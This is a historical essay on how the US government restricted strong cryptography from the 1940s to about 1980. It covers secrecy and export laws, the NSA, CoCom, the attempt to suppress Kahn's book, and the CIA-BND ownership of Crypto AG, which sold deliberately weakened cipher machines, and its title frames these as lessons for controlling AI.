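# Government Restriction of Strong Cryptography and Its Lessons for Controlling Advanced Technology

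## Ciphers, keys and the agencies that controlled them

Cryptography is the practice of keeping messages secret from anyone who intercepts them. Its basic tool is the cipher, a procedure that uses a secret value, called the key, to turn readable text into unreadable text and back. Rulers and armies have used ciphers since antiquity. Banks, telephone companies and ordinary computer users did not need them in large numbers until the last decades of the twentieth century, when computers began to exchange data over public lines.

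From the end of the Second World War until the late 1970s, the United States and its allies kept strong ciphers largely under government control. *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1981), a set of lectures for newcomers to the US National Security Agency (NSA), dates the agency's near-monopoly on the subject in America from the early 1950s to about 1970. Strict export limits lasted three decades longer.

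The history of controls on cryptography bears on whether a government can slow the spread of a technology that is useful to everyone and consists partly of knowledge. Ciphers fit that description because banks and armies want much the same thing from them, and anyone who understands the procedure can build one again. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same question. In *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung (2019) used the histories of cryptography, aerospace and biotechnology to predict how states, firms and researchers would contend over AI.

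### Keys and exhaustive key search

Gilbert Vernam, an engineer at the American telephone company AT&T, devised one of the simplest modern ciphers in 1917. Teleprinters of the time represented each letter as five marks or spaces, or five bits (Klein, 2003, *Securing Record Communications*). Vernam combined each message bit with a key bit, giving 0 if the two matched and 1 if they differed. For example, a letter with the bits 10100 and a key of 01101 becomes 11001. The receiver applies the same key to 11001 to recover 10100.

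Suppose the key has ten bits, enough to cover two letters, and the sender repeats it through the whole message. Each bit has two possible values, so there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible keys. An eavesdropper can try them all and keep the one that yields readable text, a method called exhaustive key search. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 20-bit key has about a million.

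Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a single machine soon cannot search them all in a practical amount of time. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, estimated that a 1992 personal computer could search all 40-bit keys in about a month. At that speed, searching all keys of other lengths would take the following times.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
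|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | a few thousandths of a second |
| 20 bits | about 1 million | 2 to 3 seconds |
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | 1 month |
| 56 bits | about 72,000 trillion | about 5,500 years |

The last figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a key length that is safe when a government approves it becomes unsafe as computers get faster. The search is also easy to divide, since a thousand machines can each try a thousandth of the keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, broke a 56-bit cipher by exhaustive key search on a device that, by Leung's account, cost less than $250,000 to build.

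### Cryptanalysis

Cryptanalysis is the breaking of ciphers by someone who does not have the key. Exhaustive key search is its crudest method, and much faster ones work against a badly designed cipher, such as the ten-bit example above. Because the key repeats after two letters, every other letter of the message is enciphered with the same five key bits. An analyst can take the first, third, fifth and later odd-numbered letters, try the 32 possible values of those five bits, and keep the one that produces as many e's and t's as English normally has. The same procedure then recovers the other five bits. If the message is reasonably long, the analyst needs 64 trials instead of 1,024. A 20-bit key raises this only to 128, compared with a million for exhaustive search. Lengthening the key adds little strength because the flaw is in the enciphering procedure. For this reason, Diffie and Landau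 say that the doubling rule measures a cipher's strength only if the designers did their job properly.

A cipher is unbreakable if its key is random, as long as the message and never used twice, because the intercepted text then gives an analyst no reason to prefer the true message over any other of the same length. Vernam's method achieves this with a long enough tape of random key. But users had to produce, deliver and destroy as much key as they had traffic. Klein notes that this burden confined such systems to the most sensitive messages.

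Most other machine ciphers stretch a short key into a long stream of bits, and they have no proof of security. Boak told his audience that the ciphers the NSA approved had only resisted every attack its own people could think of, and that the agency could not be certain its Soviet counterpart would do no better. An earlier volume of the lectures, *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1973), described the working aim as making an attack take too many resources to be worthwhile. An artillery spotter's coded request for fire needs protection for minutes, which a slip of paper may provide, while some top-secret messages need protection for centuries.

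Keeping a cipher's design secret makes the attacker's work even harder, since an analyst must first find out how the cipher works. By Boak's account, the NSA was spending tens of millions of dollars and tens of thousands of working hours to learn about Soviet systems, on which the Soviet Union published practically nothing. He wanted American designs to stay secret for as long as possible, even though he expected each of them to leak eventually.

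### From rotors to software

How well a government can control a cipher depends a good deal on the form in which people buy and use it. Before and during the Second World War the leading form was the rotor machine. A rotor is a disc with electrical contacts on both faces, wired so that a current entering at one letter leaves at another. The disc turns as the operator types, so the substitution changes from letter to letter. Klein counts four inventors of the device in the 1920s (an American, a German, a Dutchman and a Swede), which suggests that no country could have kept the principle to itself.

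Officials could control a particular cipher machine because they could count it, lock it up and recall it. The KL-7, a rotor machine that entered American service in 1952, cost $1,458 in 1958 with a full set of eight rotors, according to the Crypto Museum, an online collection of cipher equipment. *History of the TSEC/KL-7 ADONIS & POLLUX* (Rijmenants, 2022) calls it the first cipher machine to use electronics.

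The KW-26, which the NSA began delivering in 1957, replaced rotors with more than 800 magnetic cores and about 50 vacuum-tube circuits, which generated its key stream. It filled over half of an equipment rack. An operator set the day's key by inserting a punched card, which the machine cut when anyone reopened the door. The NSA specified the machine and the Burroughs Corporation built it; Boak (1973) put the number of machines at about 15,000. Klein writes that when the agency began retiring the KW-26 in the mid-1980s, it ordered users to return the parts that revealed the cipher for destruction, and the rest was sent to be melted down as scrap.

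These controls worked unevenly. During a military exercise in Europe in 1974, counter-intelligence teams tried to get half an hour alone with cipher equipment and ordinary radios. Boak reports that they obtained dozens of Army radios but only one of the Army's classified voice-encryption sets. The Air Force guarded its equipment less well, and the teams succeeded at three bases in a row before a custodian grew suspicious.

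Software let people encrypt without the dedicated machines that officials had been controlling. In 1981 Boak described most cipher machines as special-purpose computers with the program wired in, and a general-purpose computer can run such a program too. The first working example he remembered was from 1963, when a shipboard computer decrypted data from a Navy navigation satellite. He saw little progress after that, mainly because it was hard to check a large program for flaws or to keep other users of a shared computer away from the cipher. Civilian programmers later accepted such risks. Diffie and Landau argue that American export policy was designed for finished products from identifiable manufacturers, and that in the 1990s it failed to control programs written by loose groups of volunteers in many countries. A program is also text, so people can print it, teach from it and copy it for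 almost nothing.

### One agency with two tasks

The NSA, founded in 1952, took charge of American cryptography. From the start it has both gathered signals intelligence, by intercepting and reading other parties' communications, and provided communications security, by protecting America's own. Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) is the NSA's counterpart and close partner.

For two decades, the tasks of protecting American communications and reading foreign ones mostly supported each other. The Allies' success against Enigma, the German rotor machine, had shown American officials how their own traffic might be broken, and Klein traces the postwar recruitment of engineers and mathematicians to that lesson. Secrecy helped with both tasks because it hid the weaknesses of American ciphers and kept foreign governments from learning how to improve theirs. Boak described the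 agency's overall purpose as reading more of the opponent's traffic than the opponent could read of America's.

A net advantage requires the two sides to have different equipment. Once a manufacturer sells a strong cipher to anyone who wants it, an American bank may own the same device as a foreign ministry whose messages the NSA wants to read. Regulators also can't easily tell a civilian cipher from a military one. Diffie and Landau observe that officials can sort guns by calibre, but a cipher good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message.

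The conflict came into the open inside the National Security Agency (NSA) in the early 1970s, when the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), a civilian body, asked the agency for help with a public cipher, the future Data Encryption Standard (DES). *American Cryptology During the Cold War, 1945-1989 Book III* (1998), a classified NSA history since released in part, describes the dispute. The risk for signals intelligence was that a competent standard might spread to Third World governments, drug traffickers and terrorists. The case for a competent standard rested on the recent discovery that the Soviet Union was collecting information on a large scale from the telephone calls of the US government and its defence contractors. Frank Rowlett, a veteran American codebreaker, had argued since the war that securing one's own communications matters more in the long run than exploiting the enemy's.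 According to the history, that view prevailed, and the debate moved on to limiting the damage to intelligence.

The agencies had reason to want few people using encryption, as well as short keys. Interception equipment has to select which messages to record within a fraction of a second. Diffie and Landau point out that when few people encrypt, encryption itself marks a message as interesting. If many people encrypt, even with weak ciphers, the interceptor's storage fills with material that nobody can sort.

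But restriction also left Americans exposed. Boak acknowledged in 1981 that most military voice traffic and almost all other government voice traffic still had no protection, and that cheap commercial devices might fill the gap. He asked how the agency could teach American users to protect themselves "without educating the world", and had no answer. He worried mainly about less advanced countries, which stood to learn far more from American publications than the Soviet Union did, since Soviet cryptography was already sophisticated.

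Susan Landau's *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private-Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) describes how changes in technology and in the military's mission, with roots in the 1980s, later led the NSA to treat help for private-sector security as a national priority, even though intelligence targets could use the same systems. That help made the agency's intelligence work harder, and the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Agency* (2001) listed cheap, widely available encryption among the main challenges to that work.

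### Weak demand and the instruments of control

Diffie and Landau judge that American export controls held back the widespread use of cryptography for forty of the fifty years in which the government relied on them. Both are critics of the controls, and Diffie helped invent public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a secret, so they had no motive to exaggerate the policy's success. But their estimate does not separate the effect of the controls from the effect of low demand, and controls on something few people want will look effective until more people want it. AT&T offered Vernam's system to businesses in the 1920s, long before the postwar controls, and hardly anyone bought it. In 1981, four years after the government published a standard cipher for general use, Boak saw no rush to buy equipment that used it.

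No law restricted the use of ciphers inside the United States, but the government controlled cryptography by other means. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) covers most of them in a short policy history. The government classified its own designs. It required export licences for ciphers and for technical data about them, chiefly through the Munitions List, the State Department's list of controlled military goods. It could issue secrecy orders forbidding inventors to disclose what they had tried to patent, and a law from the interwar years prohibited the publication of diplomatic codes. It paid for much of the academic research and sought to review results before publication. It shaped the technical standards that civilian buyers followed, and it reached secret understandings with manufacturers abroad.

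## Secrecy law, export licences and a small group of contractors, 1945 to 1969

Between 1933 and 1954, Congress passed five laws that applied to cryptography, each covering a particular act, such as leaking a code, exporting a machine or patenting an invention. No single American law governed the whole field. An American who devised a cipher could sell it to another American, unless a patent application brought it to the government's attention.

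| Law | What it restricted | Who decided | Maximum fine | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law on government codes, 1933 | Disclosure of official codes and intercepted diplomatic messages by government employees | Prosecutors and courts | $10,000 | 10 years |
| Export Control Act, 1949 | Exports of goods and technical data in general | Commerce Department | $10,000 | 1 year |
| Law on codes and codebreaking, 1950 | Disclosure of classified information about ciphers and codebreaking by anyone | The agency that classified it, then prosecutors and courts | $10,000 | 10 years |
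| Invention Secrecy Act, 1951 | Disclosure of an invention under a secrecy order | Patent Office, at a defence agency's request | $10,000 | 2 years |
| Mutual Security Act, 1954 | Exports of military goods and data about them | State Department | $25,000 | 2 years |

### Official secrets and private inventions

Herbert Yardley's *The American Black Chamber* provoked the law of 1933. Yardley had run the government's codebreaking bureau until the State Department cut off its money in 1929. He published the book, an account of the bureau's work, in 1931 and began a sequel on Japanese diplomatic messages, but the government suppressed it. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1995), an internal NSA history, calls the sequel the first publication that the United States ever suppressed on grounds of national security. Congress then hurried through the 1933 law, which prohibited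 such disclosures by government employees. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) dates the law to the 1920s, which cannot be right if Yardley's book was the cause.

The 1950 law applied to everyone. Under the Espionage Act of 1917, prosecutors had to prove that a leaker meant to injure the United States, and the courts set a high standard of proof. Congress dropped the intent requirement for secrets about codes, so prosecutors could charge a reporter or a well-meaning idealist. But the law covered only classified information, so it did not apply to an engineer who worked out a cipher without access to government secrets.

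Nuclear scientists had less freedom, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about making atomic weapons secret from the moment it was created, even if a private scientist produced it without government money. Foley (2019) points out in *Regulating Contested Reality* that the NSA had no comparable law to support its demands on researchers.

Prosecuting a leak could reveal more than the leak itself had. In 1942 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the Navy had known Japan's plans before the Battle of Midway. The Navy demanded an indictment of the reporter, but a Chicago grand jury indicted nobody. Johnson considers this a blessing, since the Navy would have had to disclose far more damaging information to win a conviction.

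The Invention Secrecy Act applied to private inventors, but only those who sought a patent. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing how the invention works. Under the act, the Patent Office showed sensitive applications to the defence agencies. If an agency judged that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office withheld the patent and issued a secrecy order, which barred the inventor from publishing the idea. The inventor could claim compensation, but anyone who disclosed the idea in breach of the order risked prison and the loss of the patent.

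A secrecy order normally lasted a year, and the government could renew it. During a declared national emergency, it lasted until six months after the emergency ended. President Truman declared an emergency in December 1950 that remained in force until 1978, so secrecy orders in the 1950s and 1960s had no fixed end. The act did not reach inventors who kept a design as a trade secret or published it without seeking a patent, because they never came before the Patent Office. The orders that drew public attention, against the inventors George Davida and Carl Nicolai, came only in the late 1970s.

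### Two systems of export control

American export controls began as a wartime measure, in the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, and became a large peacetime system after the Second World War. The Export Control Act of 1949 let the executive branch decide which products and technical data needed a licence. The National Research Council notes that the act also largely exempted those decisions from public comment and review by the courts. Manufacturers therefore had few ways to contest a licence requirement.

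The Commerce Department handled goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials could not refuse every export that might help a foreign army, because armies also need lorries, clothing and copying machines. The Boeing 707 airliner had military versions that carried cargo, refuelled other aircraft and gathered intelligence, yet the government allowed foreign airlines to buy the civilian model.

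The State Department controlled ciphers under a stricter system. The Mutual Security Act of 1954 provided the legal basis for its rules, which became known as the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). They applied to everything on the Munitions List, including cryptographic devices of every kind. The list even included the simple voice scramblers that some civilians used, although Diffie and Landau say these had about as much to do with military ciphers as glowing watch dials have to do with atomic bombs.

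The two departments also differed in how they treated foreign availability, the extent to which buyers can get a comparable product from countries that do not apply the control. In 1969, in the act that replaced the one of 1949, Congress recommended for the first time that licensing officials consider foreign availability. The law on military exports had no such provision, so the State Department could refuse an American firm's sale even if the buyer could get a comparable product from a Swiss firm.

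Both systems covered equipment and also technical data, which is information about a controlled item, such as a circuit diagram or instructions for building it. Officials could treat disclosing technical data to a foreigner as an export, wherever the disclosure took place. An engineer in New Jersey who showed the plans of a cipher machine to a visitor from France might be treated as an exporter, because the visitor could take the knowledge home. The same reasoning could apply to a lecture at an American conference with foreigners in the audience.

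The munitions rules exempted information that was already published and publicly available, but they did not make clear how anyone could lawfully publish something for the first time. According to the NSA history of the 1970s, the legislation avoided the constitutional question of free speech and focused on commercial motives. The ambiguity did little harm while almost nobody outside government was writing about ciphers, but it led to a serious dispute once university researchers began to do so.

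### A licence application

Suppose that in 1960 an American company has designed a cipher attachment for teleprinters, and a bank in Brazil wants to buy twenty. The company would have to take roughly these steps.

1. The company finds out which department controls the product. It can ask for a transfer to the Commerce Department, but the State Department decides, and it treats ciphers as munitions whether the customer is a bank or an army.
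2. The company applies for a licence that names both the product and the actual customer. At the State Department, the Office of Munitions Control ran the system; it still did so under the department's State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1992).
3. The State Department consults the Department of Defense. A federal rule on technical data, which the legal reference site FindLaw reproduces, describes this consultation as the general practice before an export.
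4. The NSA, which belongs to the Department of Defense, gives its advice. The State Department relied on it especially in cryptography.
5. The State Department grants or refuses the licence. An application for a close ally has a better chance than one for a neutral country.

The company would probably wait weeks or months for an answer, longer than many businesses allow for buying even a large system. It also needed to know who the final customer was, but manufacturers often sell through dealers, who may not know who will buy the product or may not want to tell the supplier. Individual licences suited selling a few machines to a foreign ministry much better than they suited ordinary commerce.

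The NSA's advice presumably depended on things the company could not know, such as whether the agency was already reading messages from Brazil and whether the machine might end up in a government office there. This put American suppliers at a disadvantage with suspicious foreign buyers, who could reason that the United States would license only equipment whose spread its codebreakers could tolerate.

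These burdens cost American industry little in the 1950s because it had few foreign customers for ciphers. The United States also accounted for slightly more than half of the world's economy just after the war, so when its government refused an export, the buyer lost access to a large share of possible suppliers. The US government needed other governments' cooperation to close off the rest.

### CoCom and the countries outside it

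In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to agree on what to withhold from the Soviet bloc. It lasted 45 years, and its members included Japan and most of Western Europe. They drew up common lists of restricted goods, and each government then issued or refused licences to its own exporters. Sales between members were easier than sales to the Soviet Union, but many still needed approval.

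CoCom had no treaty behind it, so it depended on governments whose own companies wanted to sell to a large market in Eastern Europe. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* found that only the United States among the 17 members controlled re-exports, meaning sales by the first foreign buyer to someone else. A French company needed American permission to resell a restricted American machine it had lawfully bought, but it needed no West German permission to resell a similar machine bought from a West German supplier.

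Officials also weakened the system by listing too much. In the early years the lists included typewriters, which were probably not worth inspecting. Exporters could get important restricted products past the controls by describing them as something else. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, supplied the Soviet Union with advanced machine-tool equipment that helped make its submarines quieter. The Norwegian ministry licensed the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and the Japanese ministry registered them as older models outside the controls.

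The best-known evasions all date from after 1976 and involved computers, semiconductors and machine tools, so they are only indirect evidence about ciphers in the 1950s and 1960s. Galeev and Sastry judge that CoCom broadly worked, despite decades of complaints in Washington that it did not. Soviet buyers obtained many Western computers, but ministries and factories bid against each other for them and often used them badly.

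CoCom's members had designed its controls to keep goods from the Soviet bloc, while the NSA worried more about less advanced countries. For ciphers, this mismatch was a bigger problem than smuggling. Switzerland, the main source of commercial cipher machines, stayed outside the committee, and the United States instead dealt with the leading Swiss manufacturer, Crypto AG, through secret agreements.

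### Contractors and a small commercial market

Private companies made most American cipher equipment, but they built it under contract to the government, which was the only customer. The NSA, or one of its military predecessors, specified the cipher, and the contractor built machines to that specification. Burroughs, for example, could not sell its KW-26 cipher machine to banks, because the design was classified and the 1950 law made disclosing it a crime.

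Engineering Research Associates (ERA) built computers for the Navy's codebreakers and then for the NSA. Howard Engstrom, a Yale mathematician who had worked on Navy codebreaking during the war, left the service to help found ERA. The office-machine manufacturer Remington Rand took over the company, and Engstrom became a vice-president there before joining the NSA in the mid-1950s. He was briefly the agency's deputy director.

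Careers like Engstrom's kept expertise within a small group of people. His successor, Louis Tordella, had also come to the Navy from a university mathematics department during the war, and he stayed at the NSA until 1974. The subject was hard for an outsider to enter, even as deputy director. Joseph Ream, a CBS executive who held that post before Engstrom, knew nothing about signals intelligence and resigned after six months. In 1959 Congress exempted the agency from disclosing the names, job titles or number of its employees, so a company that wanted to hire an experienced cipher designer could not easily identify one.

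The United States licensed its main field cipher machine of the Second World War, the M-209, from the Hagelin company, which had designed it. Hagelin, later Crypto AG, was one of the few firms that made cipher machines for sale. These firms' best customers were governments that could not produce their own equipment.

The commercial market shrank after the war as more governments designed their own cipher systems. *Some bits from the 1981 NSA COMSEC Guide* (Bartl, 2015), which contains extracts from NSA lectures, reports that a handful of American electronics and computer companies saw a market for electronic cipher machines in about 1970. American firms began to compete with the Swiss for orders from governments in Africa, South America and the Middle East, and from oil companies with industrial secrets to protect. Before then, American civilians mostly had simple scramblers and manual methods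 of checking who had sent a message.

### The attempt to stop *The Codebreakers*

David Kahn, a journalist, signed a contract in 1961 to write a history of cryptography. The book was to include a chapter on the NSA, which most Americans had never heard of. Unlike Yardley, Kahn had not worked in government codebreaking, so the law of 1933 did not apply to him. Prosecutors could have used the law of 1950 against him only if he had published classified information.

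James Bamford describes the government's response to Kahn's book in *The Puzzle Palace* (1982), a history of the NSA. The NSA considered several ways of stopping or discrediting Kahn's book, including a hostile review for the press. A committee of the United States Intelligence Board, which coordinated the intelligence agencies, concluded that the book might help foreign governments protect their communications. The committee recommended discreetly discouraging Kahn and his possible publishers, but not taking legal action.

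In March 1966 Kahn's publisher, Macmillan, gave the manuscript to the government for review without asking him. Kahn and Macmillan eventually agreed to cut some passages, chiefly on the NSA's relationship with Britain's GCHQ. The cuts protected a specific diplomatic secret, but the book published in 1967 was still a long and detailed history of how people made and broke ciphers. In the second volume of the NSA's internal history, Johnson discusses the book under workforce security, directly after the cases of Jack Dunlap, who sold secrets to the Soviet Union, and Victor Hamilton, who defected there.

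The government got these cuts by persuasion, which depended on the publisher being willing to hand over the manuscript. With a less cooperative publisher, officials might have had to either allow publication in full or go to court, where they would have had to explain what was secret.

### Law, demand and expertise

Foley argues that there were "effectively no controls on encryption before the 1970s", because few people outside government used it and nobody needed explicit rules. This is correct for the use of ciphers inside the United States but too strong as a description of all controls, and Foley immediately adds that export rules did exist but attracted little notice. The claim rests on a 1979 speech by Bobby Inman, then director of the NSA. Inman was arguing that the government had too little power over private cryptography, so he had a reason to make the existing law look weak.

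The legal obstacles differed a good deal from one activity to another.

| Activity before 1970 | Obstacle in law | Other obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Using a cipher inside the United States | None | Cost, inconvenience and little sense of danger |
| Selling one's own design to Americans | None, unless a patent application led to a secrecy order | Few buyers and few skilled designers |
| Selling it abroad | A licence for each product and customer | Swiss competitors, and governments that made their own |
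| Publishing one's own research | Unclear under the rule on technical data | Few researchers outside government |
| Selling an NSA design privately | Classification, backed by up to ten years in prison | Lack of access to the design |

Events around 1970 support Foley's emphasis on demand. American firms began selling cipher machines abroad while the Munitions List still covered all such machines. The law had not loosened, so it cannot have been the only thing that had kept these firms out of foreign markets. Cheaper electronics and new customers must explain much of the change. The export rules may still have done harm, since the firms needed licences and may have offered weaker machines to get them.

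The effect of scarce expertise is harder to separate from the effect of law. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, published work in 1948 that gave cryptography a public mathematical foundation, and the NSA history dates cryptography's acceptance as an academic subject from then. Foley calls it an unheard-of subject for academic study before the 1970s. The NSA's lectures support a view between these two, describing a sparse public literature with especially little on sophisticated codebreaking. No law forbade professors to build on Shannon's work, but the people who knew which ciphers had failed, and why, mostly worked for the government and could not write about it.

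Secrecy also reduced demand, because people who do not know that anyone is listening have little reason to pay for protection. In Vietnam, many American pilots avoided an encryption system called NESTOR, which delayed each radio transmission by up to 0.6 seconds and could shorten its range by 10 percent or more. One admiral had to ground pilots who refused to use it. Signals intelligence units, which knew what interception could achieve, used the same equipment heavily almost from the start. The doubters changed their minds only after years of evidence, ending with the capture of an enemy listening unit whose logs contained thousands of transcribed American messages.

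American companies had no such evidence about their own telephones. By 1966 the NSA was fairly sure that the Soviet Union was intercepting communications from its embassy in Washington, according to the extracts that Bartl circulated. Vice-President Nelson Rockefeller warned the public plainly about a decade later, when he told reporters that anyone with something to hide should stay off the telephone.

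## Secret agreements with foreign cipher-machine makers, 1951 to 1980

In the early 1950s, American export law could stop an American company from selling a cipher machine to Egypt, but it could not stop Boris Hagelin, a Swede who designed his machines in Switzerland and built them in Stockholm. His M-209 had made him a millionaire during the war, and most foreign governments used his equipment. American codebreakers could read messages from his existing machines, but were much less sure they could read messages from the ones he was about to sell.

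So the Americans bargained with Hagelin, who first promised to keep his best machines from certain countries and in 1960 signed a contract that paid him to do so. In 1970 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought his company, Crypto AG. They called the operation Thesaurus and later Rubicon.

The evidence comes from two groups of documents. In 2014 the NSA released the papers of William Friedman, its leading codebreaker and Hagelin's friend, with many redactions. In 2020 journalists obtained a CIA history completed in 2004 and an oral history that German intelligence officials compiled in 2008. Miller (2020) reported on both histories in the *Washington Post* article *The intelligence coup of the century*, which the Daily Herald reprinted as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of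 allies and adversaries*. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* uses the same leaked papers and gives more technical detail. People in the field had suspected the company for years, and Schneier (2020) wrote in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* that the rigging was already known before these documents came out.

### A supplier beyond American law

Hagelin had moved to Switzerland to escape Swedish government controls. According to a draft NSA history, Swedish law let the state take over inventions it needed for defence, so he moved his development work to Zug in 1948. Sweden's signals intelligence service had also refused to approve his proposed sales to Indonesia, Turkey and Egypt. He opened Crypto AG in Zug in 1952.

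American officials did try one legal instrument, a secrecy order. In September 1951 the Armed Forces Security Agency, the NSA's predecessor, had the order placed on Hagelin's American patent application for a new ciphering mechanism. According to *The Gentleman's Agreement* (Reuvers and Simons, 2015), Friedman objected that Hagelin had applied for the same patent in ten other countries, where the order had no force, that nobody could keep the mechanism secret once thousands of machines were in use, and that Hagelin might sue the United States for millions of dollars. The agency withdrew the order six months later.

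Moving the company to America would have solved the problem. In 1955 Friedman casually asked Hagelin why he did not do so, and Hagelin replied that the United States would probably restrict his exports, according to Friedman's *Report of Visit to Crypto A.G. (Hagelin)* (1955).

The Americans could threaten Hagelin's business. After the war, surplus M-209s went on the market at $15 or even $2 each, and Hagelin sold only 54 machines in 1947. He believed his wartime contract ruled out the surplus sales. According to Crypto Museum, American officials used the remaining stock as leverage, since they could release more of it if he refused to cooperate. They also found his wife's cousin a government job and helped his son-in-law stay on active duty in the US Air Force. Hagelin was grateful for both favours, and he was fond of the United States anyway.

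### The unwritten agreement

In May 1951 Friedman proposed that Hagelin sell foreign governments only machines whose messages American codebreakers could read, while the CIA controlled sales of the new, stronger model. Hagelin would receive $700,000. The responsible officials did not trust Hagelin and rejected the plan twice, despite Friedman's warning that "we will be blind within a few years". Hagelin acted as if they had accepted it. He reported on his customers and in 1952 sent Friedman a nearly finished prototype of the new machine, the CX-52.

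A second attempt in December 1953 failed within two days. Hagelin had agreed to avoid a list of forbidden countries, but some members of the board overseeing American signals intelligence did not want him to see the list. It would have revealed to a foreign businessman which countries' messages the United States was trying to read.

Friedman brought a new proposal to Zug in February 1955. Parts of it remain classified, but Reuvers and Simons have reconstructed the main terms. Without payment, Hagelin would refuse to sell secure machines to the forbidden countries and would keep the NSA informed about his business. In return, the NSA would write the CX-52's manuals and tell NATO that the machine was secure if properly used. Friedman offered him time to think, but Hagelin accepted immediately and asked that nothing be put in writing.

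Friedman's report covers some thirty countries and regions and shows that Hagelin was already offering weaker machines to some customers than to others. Belgium's armed forces had ordered more than 200 CX-52s, and the French foreign ministry had ordered about 100 machines. Egypt and India had heard only about the C-52, an older design that was easier to break. When Friedman asked whether the Egyptians had complained, Hagelin said that his firm had simply stopped talking about the CX model and that the Egyptians were satisfied. Friedman also suggested treating Yugoslavia as a Soviet satellite for the time being, and Hagelin agreed.

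The agreement soon broke down, mostly on the American side. Friedman had a heart attack in April 1955 and had to hand over the negotiations. The NSA refused to write the manual for NATO, which was adopting the American KL-7 instead of Hagelin's machine. The NSA's codebreaking staff still refused to share the list of forbidden countries. Unsold CX-52s piled up in Hagelin's warehouse, and by late 1957 he had secretly sold 347 of them to Asian and Middle Eastern countries that he was supposed to refuse. He also sold to Latin America, and the NSA could hardly object because the United States would not admit that it was spying on governments there.

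### Stronger and weaker machines in the same case

The CX-52 came in several versions that looked the same from the outside. The machine enciphered each letter by moving it a number of places along the alphabet. That number depended on a set of wheels, usually six, whose rims held pins that the user could set as active or inactive. If a wheel's current pin was active, the wheel pushed a number of sliding bars, and each bar moved the letter one more place. The wheels then turned, bringing new pins into position.

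Much of the machine's strength came from how the wheels turned. On the M-209, every wheel moved one step per letter, so on a wheel with 17 pins, the pin that affects the first letter also affects the 18th, 35th and 52nd. An analyst can sort a long message into 17 groups of letters, one for each pin, and compare them. An active pin moves the letters in its group further along the alphabet, which changes how often each letter occurs. The analyst can therefore work on one wheel without knowing the settings of the others.

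On the strongest version that used pins, each wheel moved zero to five steps, depending on settings the analyst did not know. The analyst could no longer tell which letters belonged to the same pin, so the sorting method failed. An American technical committee warned in 1954 that CX-52 messages would "tax our present facilities severely".

Swapping the sliding bars produced a weaker machine. Hagelin and Friedman agreed on secret letters to identify the versions, and the firm left the letters off the machines' nameplates.

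| Version | How the wheels moved | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| CX-52a | Each wheel moved 0 to 5 steps, in a varying pattern | Strongest version with pins |
| CX-52b | All wheels moved the same fixed number of steps, from 1 to 32 | Weaker |
| CX-52c | Like the M-209, with which it could exchange messages | Weakest |
| CX-52/RT | A tape of random key replaced the pins | Unbreakable if used properly |

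By 1957, as Friedman learned on another visit, Crypto AG was making each machine in three grades: the best for Western countries, a medium grade for friendly neutrals, and the weakest for most of Asia and the Middle East. The firm also made two pocket devices of the same shape. The green CD-55, which any customer could buy, worked like the M-209, while the grey CD-57, for NATO members and friendly countries, had a stronger mechanism.

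A manufacturer could also weaken a good machine through its manual. Suppose a wheel has 25 pins, and the manual recommends a setting that moves it five steps at a time. Only five of the pins will be used, and the wheel will repeat its pattern after every fifth letter. A customer who follows the instructions has no obvious reason to worry. The National Security Archive (2020), a research group that publishes declassified documents, says that the exact method of limiting the CX-52 is unknown, but that Friedman's letters support the theory that different customers received different manuals. The leaked papers also support this theory. According to Crypto Museum, the CIA and NSA agreed in the 1960s to rewrite the manuals so that customers would get different ideas of how to use the machines securely.

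### From payments to ownership

Relations with Hagelin improved once the CIA took over from the NSA in 1958 and put the terms in writing. The CIA first planned to buy his firm for $2 million, but accountants valued the firm at less and the NSA withdrew its support. In November 1960 Hagelin signed a licensing agreement instead. He could sell anything to NATO countries, Sweden and Switzerland, while a chart set out what he could sell to everyone else. According to Crypto Museum, he received $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year as a consultant. The Daily Herald article gives $855,000 and $70,000. The CIA also paid $10,000 at a time for marketing, so that governments would buy from Hagelin rather than from a rival the agency could not influence.

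The new agreement worked better than the old one. Hagelin persuaded Brazil to exchange its random-tape machines for a model whose messages the NSA could read. Crypto Museum reports that by 1969 Argentina was the only country still using a Hagelin machine that the NSA could not attack.

The shift to electronics then let the NSA influence the machines' design. Hagelin had done most of the design work on the mechanical machines, and his engineers knew little about electronic circuits. Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, first tried his approach on the mechanical CX-52. Some settings made that machine repeat its key after a short cycle. Jenks removed this obvious fault but made the wheels move in a predictable pattern that he could attack. Hagelin knew about the weakness but did not disclose it, and Crypto AG advertised the new model, the CX-52M, as more secure. Customers ordered it in large numbers.

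Electronic cipher machines used shift registers, circuits that turn a short key into a long stream of bits. For example, a register might hold four bits, starting with 1000. At each step it sends out the leftmost bit and moves the other three one place to the left. It then fills the empty place on the right with 0 if two chosen bits from the previous step match, or 1 if they differ. If it compares the first and second bits, the output repeats every 15 bits (100010011010111). If it compares the first and third, the output repeats every 6 bits (100010). The two circuits differ by one connection, which a customer cannot see by looking at the case.

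No manufacturer could sell a machine with such an obvious fault. Real machines combined larger registers, and Jenks wanted a circuit whose output would look random but repeat often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. The German history gives two rules that the agencies later adopted for weakened designs. The usual statistical tests must not detect the weakness, and if someone does find it, it must pass for an error in building or using the machine.

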